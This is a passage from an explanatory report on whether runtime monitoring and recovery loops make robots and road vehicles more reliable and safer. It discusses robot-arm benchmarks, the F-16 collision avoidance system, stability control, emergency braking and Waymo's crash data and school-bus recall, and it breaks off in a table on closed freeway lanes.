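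## Does runtime monitoring make robots more reliable?

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips without a monitor. It hits something on four, gets stuck on six and completes the other 90. With a monitor, it stops in time on all ten bad trips, but also on five that would have gone well. This prevents all four collisions but reduces completed deliveries from 90 to 85.

Whether monitoring makes a robot more reliable depends on whether its owner cares most about detecting failures, avoiding harm or finishing tasks. Researchers can measure how often the robot detects failures from recordings, but to measure the effect on harm or task completion, they have to run the robot with and without the feedback loop under the same conditions.

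### Recovering without help

Robots sometimes correct their own mistakes without a monitor. A robot that drops a pen may pick it up again, so the benefit of a recovery loop is only the improvement over how the robot performs without it.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, measured how often this happens on a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy attempted each task 20 times, for 320 runs in total.

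The best policy, a vision-language-action model called π0.5, recovered from 8 of 26 mistakes (31 per cent) and completed 56 per cent of its runs. The worst at recovering was SmolVLA, a model about an eighth of the size, which recovered from 1 of 31 (3 per cent) and completed 33 per cent. The larger model is probably better at recovering, but the counts are too small to estimate either rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 17 to 50 per cent for π0.5 and from 1 to 16 per cent for SmolVLA.

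Recovery also depended on the task. π0.5 recovered from 6 of 12 mistakes while packing snacks and from none of 8 while sorting blocks. It packed all the snacks in 11 runs, and 6 of those runs included a recovery. If a monitor had permanently stopped the arm at the first dropped snack, those 6 runs would have failed.

The benchmark's count of recovery opportunities evidently leaves out some failures. One policy failed all 20 of its sorting runs, but Yu and Qiu recorded only seven opportunities to recover in those runs. The percentages depend on what they judged to be an opportunity.

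### Finishing more tasks

Three studies from 2026 compared success with and without a recovery loop. In one, Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack, which retraces the arm's path after an alarm. In another, Wen and colleagues tested ForkCast, which predicts the results of several repairs and picks one.

In the third method, from *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model monitors the robot through four cameras. If something is blocking the task, the model selects a repair, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on its peg, and a separate recovery policy carries it out. The model then checks that the scene is workable, and the original policy starts a new attempt.

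| Method and test | Runs per version | Success without loop (%) | Success with loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, simulated long tasks, SmolVLA | 2,500 | 61.0 | 68.4 |
| Backtrack, simulated long tasks, π0-FAST | 2,500 | 85.3 | 92.4 |
| Backtrack, simulated long tasks, π0.5 | 2,500 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| ForkCast, simulated tasks, object hidden or displaced | 60 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| ForkCast, simulated tasks, no disturbance | 30 | 53.3 | 76.7 |
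| Recova, four tasks on real robots | 80 | 77.5 | 87.5 |

Backtrack has the strongest statistical evidence because of its many runs. Both versions had the same time limit, and retreats counted toward it, so the gain doesn't come from giving the robot more time.

Its results show that a high detection rate can achieve little on its own. With SmolVLA, about 790 of the 2,500 long runs still failed, although the monitor had raised an alarm in all but 23 of them. Retreating and trying again prevented only about one in five failures.

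False alarms did less damage than one might expect. With π0-FAST, the loop interrupted 34 per cent of runs, although only 15 per cent had failed without it, so more than half of the interrupted runs would probably have succeeded anyway. Success still rose by seven percentage points, because a needless retreat usually only delayed the robot.

Needless retreats matter more when a policy seldom fails. Landeg and Tambe express the trade-off as

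change in success rate = cF − bS

where F and S are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without the loop, c is the share of failures it rescues, and b is the share of successes it spoils. Suppose a loop rescues half of all failures and spoils 1 per cent of successes. For a policy that succeeds 61 per cent of the time, it adds about 19 percentage points. For one that succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time, as π0.5 did on one set of short tasks, it adds 0.4 points and removes almost 1, so the robot would do better without it.

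On the shorter tasks, where the policies already succeeded 85 to 99 per cent of the time, changes in success rate ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 5.1. Poor settings can also reduce success on long tasks. When the researchers lowered π0.5's alarm threshold to 0.90 and allowed retreats three times as long, its success rate fell from 94.7 to 92.8 per cent.

A loop can look better than it is when its gain is measured on the same runs used to choose its settings. The researchers chose each policy's settings using three batches of runs, then tested them on two more. For SmolVLA and π0-FAST, the gain hardly changed. For π0.5, it fell from 2.2 points on the first three batches to 0.7 on the other two. The table's figure of 1.6 points combines all five batches and is probably too high. All the runs were in a simulator, where a retreating arm cannot break anything.

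### Did the loop choose the right repair?

On disturbed tasks, ForkCast had 18 successes in 60 runs instead of 8. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from prediction. Wen and colleagues tested a loop in which an ordinary motion planner located the object again and reached for it on a fixed schedule. This loop succeeded in 13 of the 60 disturbed runs and 21 of 30 undisturbed runs, compared with 23 undisturbed runs for ForkCast and 16 for the policy alone. The motion planner may simply have grasped objects better than the policy. Choosing actions rather than following a fixed schedule does seem to matter in some cases, since a fixed schedule of camera movements lowered success on undisturbed tasks from 53 to 37 per cent.

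The tests of ForkCast used disturbances that suited its available repairs. In half of the disturbed runs, a thin pillar hid the object from the main camera, and one of ForkCast's repairs moves the camera. In the other half, the object slid four centimetres, and another repair locates the object again. A worn gripper or an ambiguous instruction would have been a harder test, because neither repair addresses those problems.

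ForkCast also takes time that its success rates don't reflect. Each decision takes 1.44 seconds of computing, plus the time to move the camera to other viewpoints. The simulated runs limited the arm to 240 control steps, but camera movements didn't count towards that limit. On the real robot, one viewpoint required raising the whole platform, which took about five seconds.

The real robot performed two tasks, moving a sponge and putting a can into an opening, each with a clear view and an obstructed one. ForkCast raised the success rate in all four settings, with 30 trials of each version per setting. But the team had first adapted ForkCast using 360 practice movements from the same settings, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work in an unfamiliar one.

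Recova has the same limitation. Its developers built a simulated copy of each workstation, used a coding agent to find ways the task could go wrong in the simulation, and prepared six or seven repairs per task. They then tested Recova on the same tasks, which were packing a pencil box, stacking rings, and drawing and discarding mahjong tiles. The largest gains were on the pencil box and the rings, where one misplaced object can block the remaining steps.

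With the repairs, the number of successes in 80 trials rose from 62 to 70. If the repairs had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Success rose on all four tasks, which makes a real effect more plausible, but two of the increases were a single extra success in 20 trials. Repairing and trying again also takes longer than a single attempt, which the success rates do not reflect.

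Further training made a much bigger difference. The policy succeeded in 19 of 80 trials before it was trained on data from supervised work on the real robots, and in 62 afterwards. For a poorly trained robot, improving the policy may be more useful than adding repairs.

Liu and colleagues also report better simulation results than earlier systems, but those systems used different policies and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the recovery loop.

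### Preventing harm

Cao and colleagues tested a protective stop on a faulty simulated arm. The stop usually kept the arm inside its permitted workspace but did not help it finish tasks.

The results for individual faults show that many stops were unnecessary. In 30 of the faulty runs, a constant force of 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram, pushed on the arm's hand. Without the monitor, the arm never left its workspace in these runs and completed 12 tasks. With the monitor, it was stopped in 15 runs and completed 10 tasks. The monitor was clearly useful against a stronger push of 25 newtons, where it reduced the number of exits from the workspace from 20 to 7.

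The alarms during the weaker push were not necessarily false, because the push had changed how the arm moved and may have invalidated its safety certificate. But an invalid certificate does not always lead to harm. When the researchers added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate in a simpler simulated system, about 47 per cent of a million runs triggered an alarm, although none would have left the safe region.

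The monitor interrupted none of the 30 fault-free runs, and the arm completed 26 of them both with and without the monitor. With so few runs, however, the true interruption rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

To finish more tasks, the arm had to correct its movements instead of only stopping. Cao and colleagues collected three extra runs with each fault and used them to estimate how the hand moved in response to each command, so that the software could compensate. For example, if a fault turned every movement 90 degrees to the left, the software replaced the policy's "forward" commands with "right". With this correction, the arm completed 101 of the 180 faulty runs, compared with 10 when it only stopped, and it left its workspace in one run.

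This is a much better result than the stop achieved, but the faults were easy to correct because a simple linear formula can describe a rotated command or a constant push almost exactly. Such a formula would not help an arm with a dirty camera or a cracked finger, for which a protective stop might still be the best response.

### Repairing the cause instead of the symptoms

A feedback loop may make needless repairs when several things go wrong at once. If a drone's camera fails, the program that combines its images has no input, and neither does the network that identifies objects in them. A loop that treats these as three separate faults may restart all three when only the camera needs restarting.

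Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues (2025), in *Who Is Responsible?*, studied this problem in ROS 2, a widely used software framework in which a robot runs as many small programs that exchange messages. They caused three faults at the same time in a camera system of the kind a drone might carry. One version of their loop simply tried the repair with the highest estimated chance of success. The full version also took account of which programs depended on which, how serious each fault was and how long each repair would take. It ranked repairs of equally serious faults by

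cost = (1 − chance of success) + (repair time / longest repair time)

and tried the cheapest first. Suppose restarting a program has a 40 per cent chance of success and takes 2 seconds, while shutting it down completely and launching it again has a 60 per cent chance and takes 10. The simpler loop would relaunch the program because that is more likely to work. By the formula, the restart costs 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the relaunch costs 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the full version would try the restart first.

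Over 162 runs of each version, unnecessary relaunches fell from an average of 1.01 per run to 0.07. But the camera system was down for about five seconds per run with both versions. A relaunch took about as long as a restart, and the loop could relaunch several programs at once. Avoiding relaunches would save more time on a robot that has to recalibrate a sensor after each one.

The loop's estimates of what was likely to be wrong did not need to be accurate. For poor image recognition, its estimates made one cause eight times as likely as either of the other two, but all three were equally common in the tests. However, the loop's list included a repair for every fault in the tests, whereas real robots will sometimes have faults that nobody has listed.

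These tests compared different versions of a loop. Wiedholz and colleagues also ran theirs on a simulated underwater robot that had to find and inspect a pipeline while its thrusters failed and the water became murky. With the loop, the robot inspected an average of 62.7 metres. In an earlier study by another team, it inspected 33.2 metres without any loop. The comparison is imperfect because Wiedholz's team excluded nine of its 100 runs where the search took unusually long, including some where the robot may never have found the pipeline.

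A much simpler loop from the earlier study, with a fixed response to each fault, also reached 62.7 metres. For faults that designers can predict and that occur one at a time, most of the benefit may come from having any suitable response.

### Taking over from a pilot

Laboratory tests last minutes and involve a few objects on a table. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has a much longer record in the field. The US Air Force began using it in 2014, after years of development with Lockheed Martin and NASA. It protects pilots who are about to fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on something else.

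The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and takes over when the path would only just clear the ground. This design also uses the Simplex principle, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

The height at which the software must take over depends on how steep the dive is. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second over flat ground, needs one second to roll upright, and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In a 30-degree dive, it loses about 100 metres during the roll and 140 during the pull-up, so the software must take over at least 240 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, the software must take over at about 680 metres. At 500 metres, it would therefore be too late to save the aircraft in the steeper dive, although a pilot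 in the shallower one would still have time to recover.

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a cautious system would constantly interrupt them, and they might switch it off. The developers therefore gave their system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Waiting until the last moment to act meets the second requirement because a pilot who intends to pull up will normally have done so already. The pilot can also override the system.

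By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one case in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. The system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive.

This record relies on someone judging after each activation whether the pilot would have died, rather than on a comparison between similar aircraft with and without the system. That judgement is uncertain because the pilot may have been about to pull up, but the system's late takeover makes it easier. When the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is seconds from the ground, there is little doubt that it would have crashed. Backtrack's alarms are much harder to judge individually, because many of the runs it interrupts would have succeeded.

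The F-16 also has an easier problem than most robots. Engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls, the terrain does not move, and pulling up is nearly always the right way to avoid it. A robot folding cloth or crossing a busy pavement has no single escape manoeuvre that works so often.

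## Does runtime monitoring make road vehicles safer?

Like the F-16's collision avoidance system, electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking each deal with one kind of emergency. Carmakers have sold millions of similar cars with and without them, so researchers can compare crash rates and estimate how much each feedback loop contributes to safety. A driverless taxi has many loops that always work together, so its safety record is much harder to attribute to any one of them.

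### Correcting a skid

Electronic stability control uses the steering angle and speed to predict how fast the car should rotate, and compares this with the rate a sensor measures. Suppose a car takes a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 20 metres per second. It should rotate at 20/100 = 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees, per second. If it rotates at only 8 degrees per second, the front wheels are sliding and the car is heading for the outside of the bend. If it rotates at 16 degrees per second, the rear wheels are sliding and the car is beginning to spin.

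According to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*, the computer responds by braking individual wheels, which pulls the car towards the braked side. In a left-hand bend, braking the left rear wheel turns the car further into the bend, while braking the right front wheel resists a spin. It can also reduce engine power, according to USDOT's *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (2013). The system keeps measuring and correcting until the car follows the steering again.

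The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared otherwise identical models with and without electronic stability control. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004) reports that equipped cars had about 40 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes and less than half as many fatal ones. This comparison removes differences in size and design. But the researchers counted crashes per vehicle rather than per mile, so they could not correct for how far people drove.

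Later estimates also show a large benefit, though its size varies. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* reports that stability control roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash, while NHTSA estimates a 38 per cent reduction for cars. The effect on crashes of all kinds is much smaller, because stability control cannot help when, for example, a driver runs a red light. An NHTSA evaluation found that police-reported crashes fell by 8 per cent for cars and 10 per cent for light trucks and vans.

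According to NHTSA, US rules have required electronic stability control on every new car and light truck since model year 2012. The requirement spreads the benefit, but it also means researchers can no longer compare new cars with and without the system.

### Braking for the vehicle ahead

Automatic emergency braking monitors the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is closing. A car travelling 10 metres per second faster than the one in front, and able to brake at 7 metres per second squared, needs a gap of 10² / (2 × 7), or just over 7 metres, to match the other car's speed. Packed snow might allow only 3 metres per second squared, so the car would need almost 17 metres and would have to start braking earlier.

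The largest US studies of the system come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers share data. The carmakers have an interest in good results, but MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, does the analysis. The 2025 PARTS report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, linked the equipment lists of 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

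The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they used a second type of crash to estimate exposure. A car's own emergency brake should have little effect on how often other drivers hit it from behind. The number of times this happens therefore gives a rough measure of how much equipped and unequipped cars drive in traffic. The calculation is

reduction = 1 − (A/B) / (C/D)

where A is the number of equipped cars that hit the vehicle ahead, B is the number of equipped cars that another vehicle hit from behind, and C and D are the same counts for unequipped cars. The counts were 115,248 and 364,432 for equipped cars, and 467,649 and 618,350 for unequipped ones. The two ratios are 0.32 and 0.76, which gives a reduction of 58 per cent.

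Part of that difference has other causes, since new cars tend to crash less anyway and most of them have automatic braking. After adjusting for the car's age, the driver, the road and the weather, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49 per cent, with a confidence interval of 48 to 50.

That narrow interval covers only random error. If needless braking made equipped cars 5 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, B would be too large and the true reduction would be about 46 per cent. On the other hand, the data record whether a car had the system but not whether it was switched on. If a tenth of drivers had switched it off, the system, when on, would prevent about 54 per cent of these crashes. Every equipped car also had a collision warning, so the estimate combines the effects of the warning and the automatic braking.

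Other patterns suggest that the system causes most of the reduction. The reduction was 46 per cent for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023. Models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also did worse on the road. The reduction was smaller in the dark, on wet roads and on bends, where a sensor may detect the vehicle ahead later or the tyres may grip less.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same method to estimate the effect on injuries. The table gives the percentage reduction in the type of crash each system is meant to prevent. A dash means the study found no statistically significant reduction.

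| System | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking for vehicles | 49.1 | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 8.5 (injury crashes only) | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Lane departure warning only | – | – | – |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3 | 9.2 | – |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4 | 10.6 | 12 |

Braking for pedestrians and cyclists had a much smaller effect, perhaps because they are harder to recognise and can step or ride into the road at the last moment. For vehicles that drift off the road, a warning alone had no clear effect, but systems that also steered had a small one. The confidence intervals overlap, so the data do not prove that steering made the difference, though it would make sense for a correction to help more than an alarm that the driver may ignore.

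CollisionWeek (2026) reports similar results from a study by the University of Michigan and General Motors. Injury crashes were 57 per cent less likely with automatic braking and 14 per cent less likely with lane keeping.

PARTS's latest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which the systems might work less well. It found that cars with automatic braking were overrepresented among cars that hit the vehicle ahead on ice, snow and bends. This fits the braking calculation above, but the cause may partly be geographical. If drivers in snowy states own more of the newer cars with automatic braking, those cars will make up a larger share of crashes on snow even if the system works as well there as elsewhere.

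### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published crash data for 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in and around Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82 per cent lower, or 841 fewer crashes. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, but leave out freeways.

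The human rate comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because both vehicles in a collision between human drivers contribute to the total mileage. Waymo has to report injury crashes that an ordinary driver might not report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent. The exact correction is uncertain, but most of the difference remains without it.

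Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives 70 per cent of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet's own rate is 1.2, the reduction is 75 per cent with this adjustment and 57 per cent without it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, uses the same method.

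The mileage data do not allow a similar adjustment for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive more late at night than other cars, the comparison underestimates their advantage.

The IIHS checked the record independently with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo.

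The two analyses agree less well for San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues did not add unreported crashes, and their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its own analysis and 76 per cent fewer in the other. For police-reportable crashes of all severities, the IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it is based on just two crashes.

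Empty taxis account for some of the reduction in injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that the IIHS analysed had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent in Waymo's data, and a Waymo car's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. At the average human rate in the IIHS study, about 0.022 per million miles, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. That number is so small that one or two more or fewer crashes would greatly change the result.

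### What caused the reduction?

Waymo's data are strong evidence that its service as a whole has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where it operates, but they do not show how much of the reduction comes from monitoring. The software cannot get drunk or look at a phone, and it is designed to obey speed limits. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and maintains them. Remote assistants help too, and Waymo cites them as one reason it has been able to expand safely.

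Waymo's published crash record can't show how many crashes monitoring prevents, because Waymo has no comparable fleet driving without monitors. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and the driverless fleet has 18. Monitoring would have prevented two crashes if the same cars would have had 20 without it, or 42 if they would have had 60, and the published record would be the same in both cases.

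The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, many with automatic braking and similar aids, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. Modern cars alone therefore do not explain Waymo's advantage, but any other difference between a driverless taxi and a person in a new car could.

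Comparing different types of crash offers some clues. For each type, the table shows how many injury crashes Waymo's cars had and how many Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 |
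| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48 |

The large reduction at intersections could come from detecting other drivers' mistakes, which would be a benefit of monitoring the surroundings. It could also come from never running a red light, which may only require following a rule.

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because another driver is often the one who fails to stop. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but the exact figure is very uncertain because there were only two such crashes. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often, a difference that could still be due to chance.

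Even the 91 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of emergency braking, because a car that always leaves a long gap seldom needs to brake hard. PARTS could compare cars with and without an emergency brake while adjusting for differences between drivers, but Waymo's cars all combine emergency braking with careful following.

### A good average with a bad exception

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous in a rare setting. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, including 100,000 past one unusual kind of road layout. Human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary roads and 5 at these layouts. The fleet has 0.6 on ordinary roads but 50 at the layouts, ten times the human rate.

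| | Miles (millions) | Human crashes | Fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.9 | 379.6 | 59.9 |
| Unusual layouts | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 380.1 | 64.9 |

The fleet has 83 per cent fewer crashes overall. If it drove as well as people do at the unusual layouts, the figure would be 84 per cent. That one-point difference is too small for anyone to notice the problem, even though the error has caused about four or five extra crashes.

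Crash statistics exclude dangerous errors that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it also excludes errors in freeway construction zones. Waymo could therefore have a low crash rate despite the repeated errors near school buses and construction zones that led to its recalls.

Conversely, a few widely reported errors do not show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. In the example, taking the fleet off the road because of the five crashes at unusual layouts would lead to about 315 more crashes overall if people drove those miles instead. It would be better to keep the fleet away from those layouts until engineers had fixed the problem.

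### Data that would isolate the effect

The clearest test would be to give a new monitor to a random half of a fleet and keep the driving software, routes and remote assistance the same for every car. A company could do this by introducing the monitor in stages and choosing at random which cars receive it first, whereas withholding a monitor that already works would be hard to justify.

Such a test needs a great many miles because injury crashes are rare. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each half of the fleet must drive about

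7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

million miles, where r₁ and r₂ are the crash rates per million miles without and with the new monitor. Suppose r₁ is 0.67, Waymo's current rate, and the monitor prevents a fifth of these crashes. Then r₂ is 0.536, and each half needs about 530 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in early 2026, the test would take about five years. If the monitor halved the crash rate, eight months would be enough.

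Companies could get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as emergency braking or near misses. But these events are less closely related to injuries, and a monitor that braked needlessly would increase the amount of emergency braking. Companies could also run the monitor on every car without letting it act, and record when it would have intervened. Engineers could then check how many of those alarms came before a real crash or near miss. They would still have to use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the car had braked, including how the driver behind would have reacted.

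To judge from ordinary driving records whether runtime monitoring makes cars safer, researchers would need to know which software each car was running, when its monitors raised alarms and what the car did next. They would also need to know how far the cars drove in particular settings, such as streets with a stopped school bus. Waymo's public comparison combines all its software versions, so it cannot show whether an individual update helped.

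US rules do not require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They found 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars but had no mileage to compare them with. They recommend compulsory monthly mileage reports for each location, with separate totals for driving with and without human supervision. They also recommend that crash reports state who or what was driving immediately before the impact. These reports would allow fair comparisons between companies, but isolating the effect of a runtime monitor would also require records of its alarms.

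## Do corrections learned from a fleet hold?

A driverless car can correct its steering many times a second, but it cannot repair its own software, so the company handles software faults through a slower feedback loop that covers the whole fleet. The company collects incidents from the cars' records, the police and the public. Engineers look for a common cause, then change either the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive. The company then monitors the fleet to see whether the incidents stop. These are the same phases as in MAPE-K, but people do much of the work and one cycle takes weeks.

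A change to the operating limits only keeps the cars away from the problem, but it can take effect within a day, as it did after a Waymo car drove into a flood in April 2026. A software change may solve the problem, but engineers first have to find the cause, then write and test the change. It also goes to thousands of cars, so any new mistake in it reaches all of them.

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo used this loop to try to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes. Both kinds of incident continued after the company updated the cars.

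### The school-bus update

Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and by mid-September it was in wide use. According to Waymo's recall report, the software then wrongly classified some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on too early.

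The rule about blocking buses was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before. It became dangerous when another part of the software began sending it different predictions. Testing the predictions alone could easily have missed the fault. To find it, engineers would probably have had to run the complete software on many encounters with stopped school buses.

The first known event was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles (8 kilometres) per hour for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped on the same date, then drove around the front of a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely, because the fleet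 was already driving about two million miles a week.

That month, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses and found the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The fix gives staying stopped for a bus with active signals a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. This should work even if the car still wrongly predicts that it is blocking the bus, but it would not help a car that failed to recognise the signals.

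Meanwhile, Austin's school district had been using its bus cameras to count violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about eight hours a day, around the times when school buses run. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district was still asking for this in late January.

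On 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether the company had developed a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall made the correction part of the public record without changing the vehicles.

### Did the update reduce the violations?

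The violations continued. On 1 December a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's statement in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On 19 December another drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January, the first after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. By 23 January the district's count of violations had risen from 19 to 23.

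Even so, violations became less frequent. There were four in the roughly seven school weeks between 17 November and 23 January, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. If the true rate had not changed, a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Waymo's national mileage roughly doubled between October and February. If its Austin mileage also doubled, violations per mile fell by about 80 per cent.

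On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether their recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will also investigate what caused the incidents.

Most of the incidents came after the remedy, but it may still have reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there were 1.5 incidents a week for nine school weeks before the remedy and 0.5 a week for 35 school weeks after it, the totals would be 13.5 and 17.5. About 56 per cent of the incidents would then come after the remedy, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says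 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation with them.

Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because an incident can count without a citation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), from the earlier investigation, covers any alleged case Waymo knows of, including a car that passes a bus just as the stop arm begins to extend.

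If Waymo is right, there have been no violations since the end of March. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between then and the start of the query, and at the winter rate of 0.6 a week, the district would have recorded about 12 more violations. Their absence would be hard to attribute to luck, provided that the district kept reviewing its cameras and issuing citations as before. It would suggest that changes made after the recall fixed much of the remaining problem.

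The company also said in December 2025 that it believed the November update had made its cars perform better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January its safety chief told a local television station that the cars met thousands of school buses safely every week and that none of the incidents in question had involved a collision, Blad reports.

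School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts the number of times people illegally passed school buses in Austin at a little over 7,000, apparently for a year. At 0.6 illegal passes a week, Waymo's cars would add about 22 in a 36-week school year, or 0.3 per cent of that total. They would be better than the average driver only if they accounted for more than 0.3 per cent of encounters with stopped school buses in Austin. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number this comparison needs, but Waymo has not published it.

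### Closed freeway lanes

The corrections on freeways went through more rounds. The table shows how many times Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or construction zones and what the company or its regulator did next. The entries come from Waymo's June recall, which the company amended in July, and from Rivers's account of the company's November recall.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Response |
|---|---|---|
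| 11 April | 1 (Phoenix) | Review began on 20 April |
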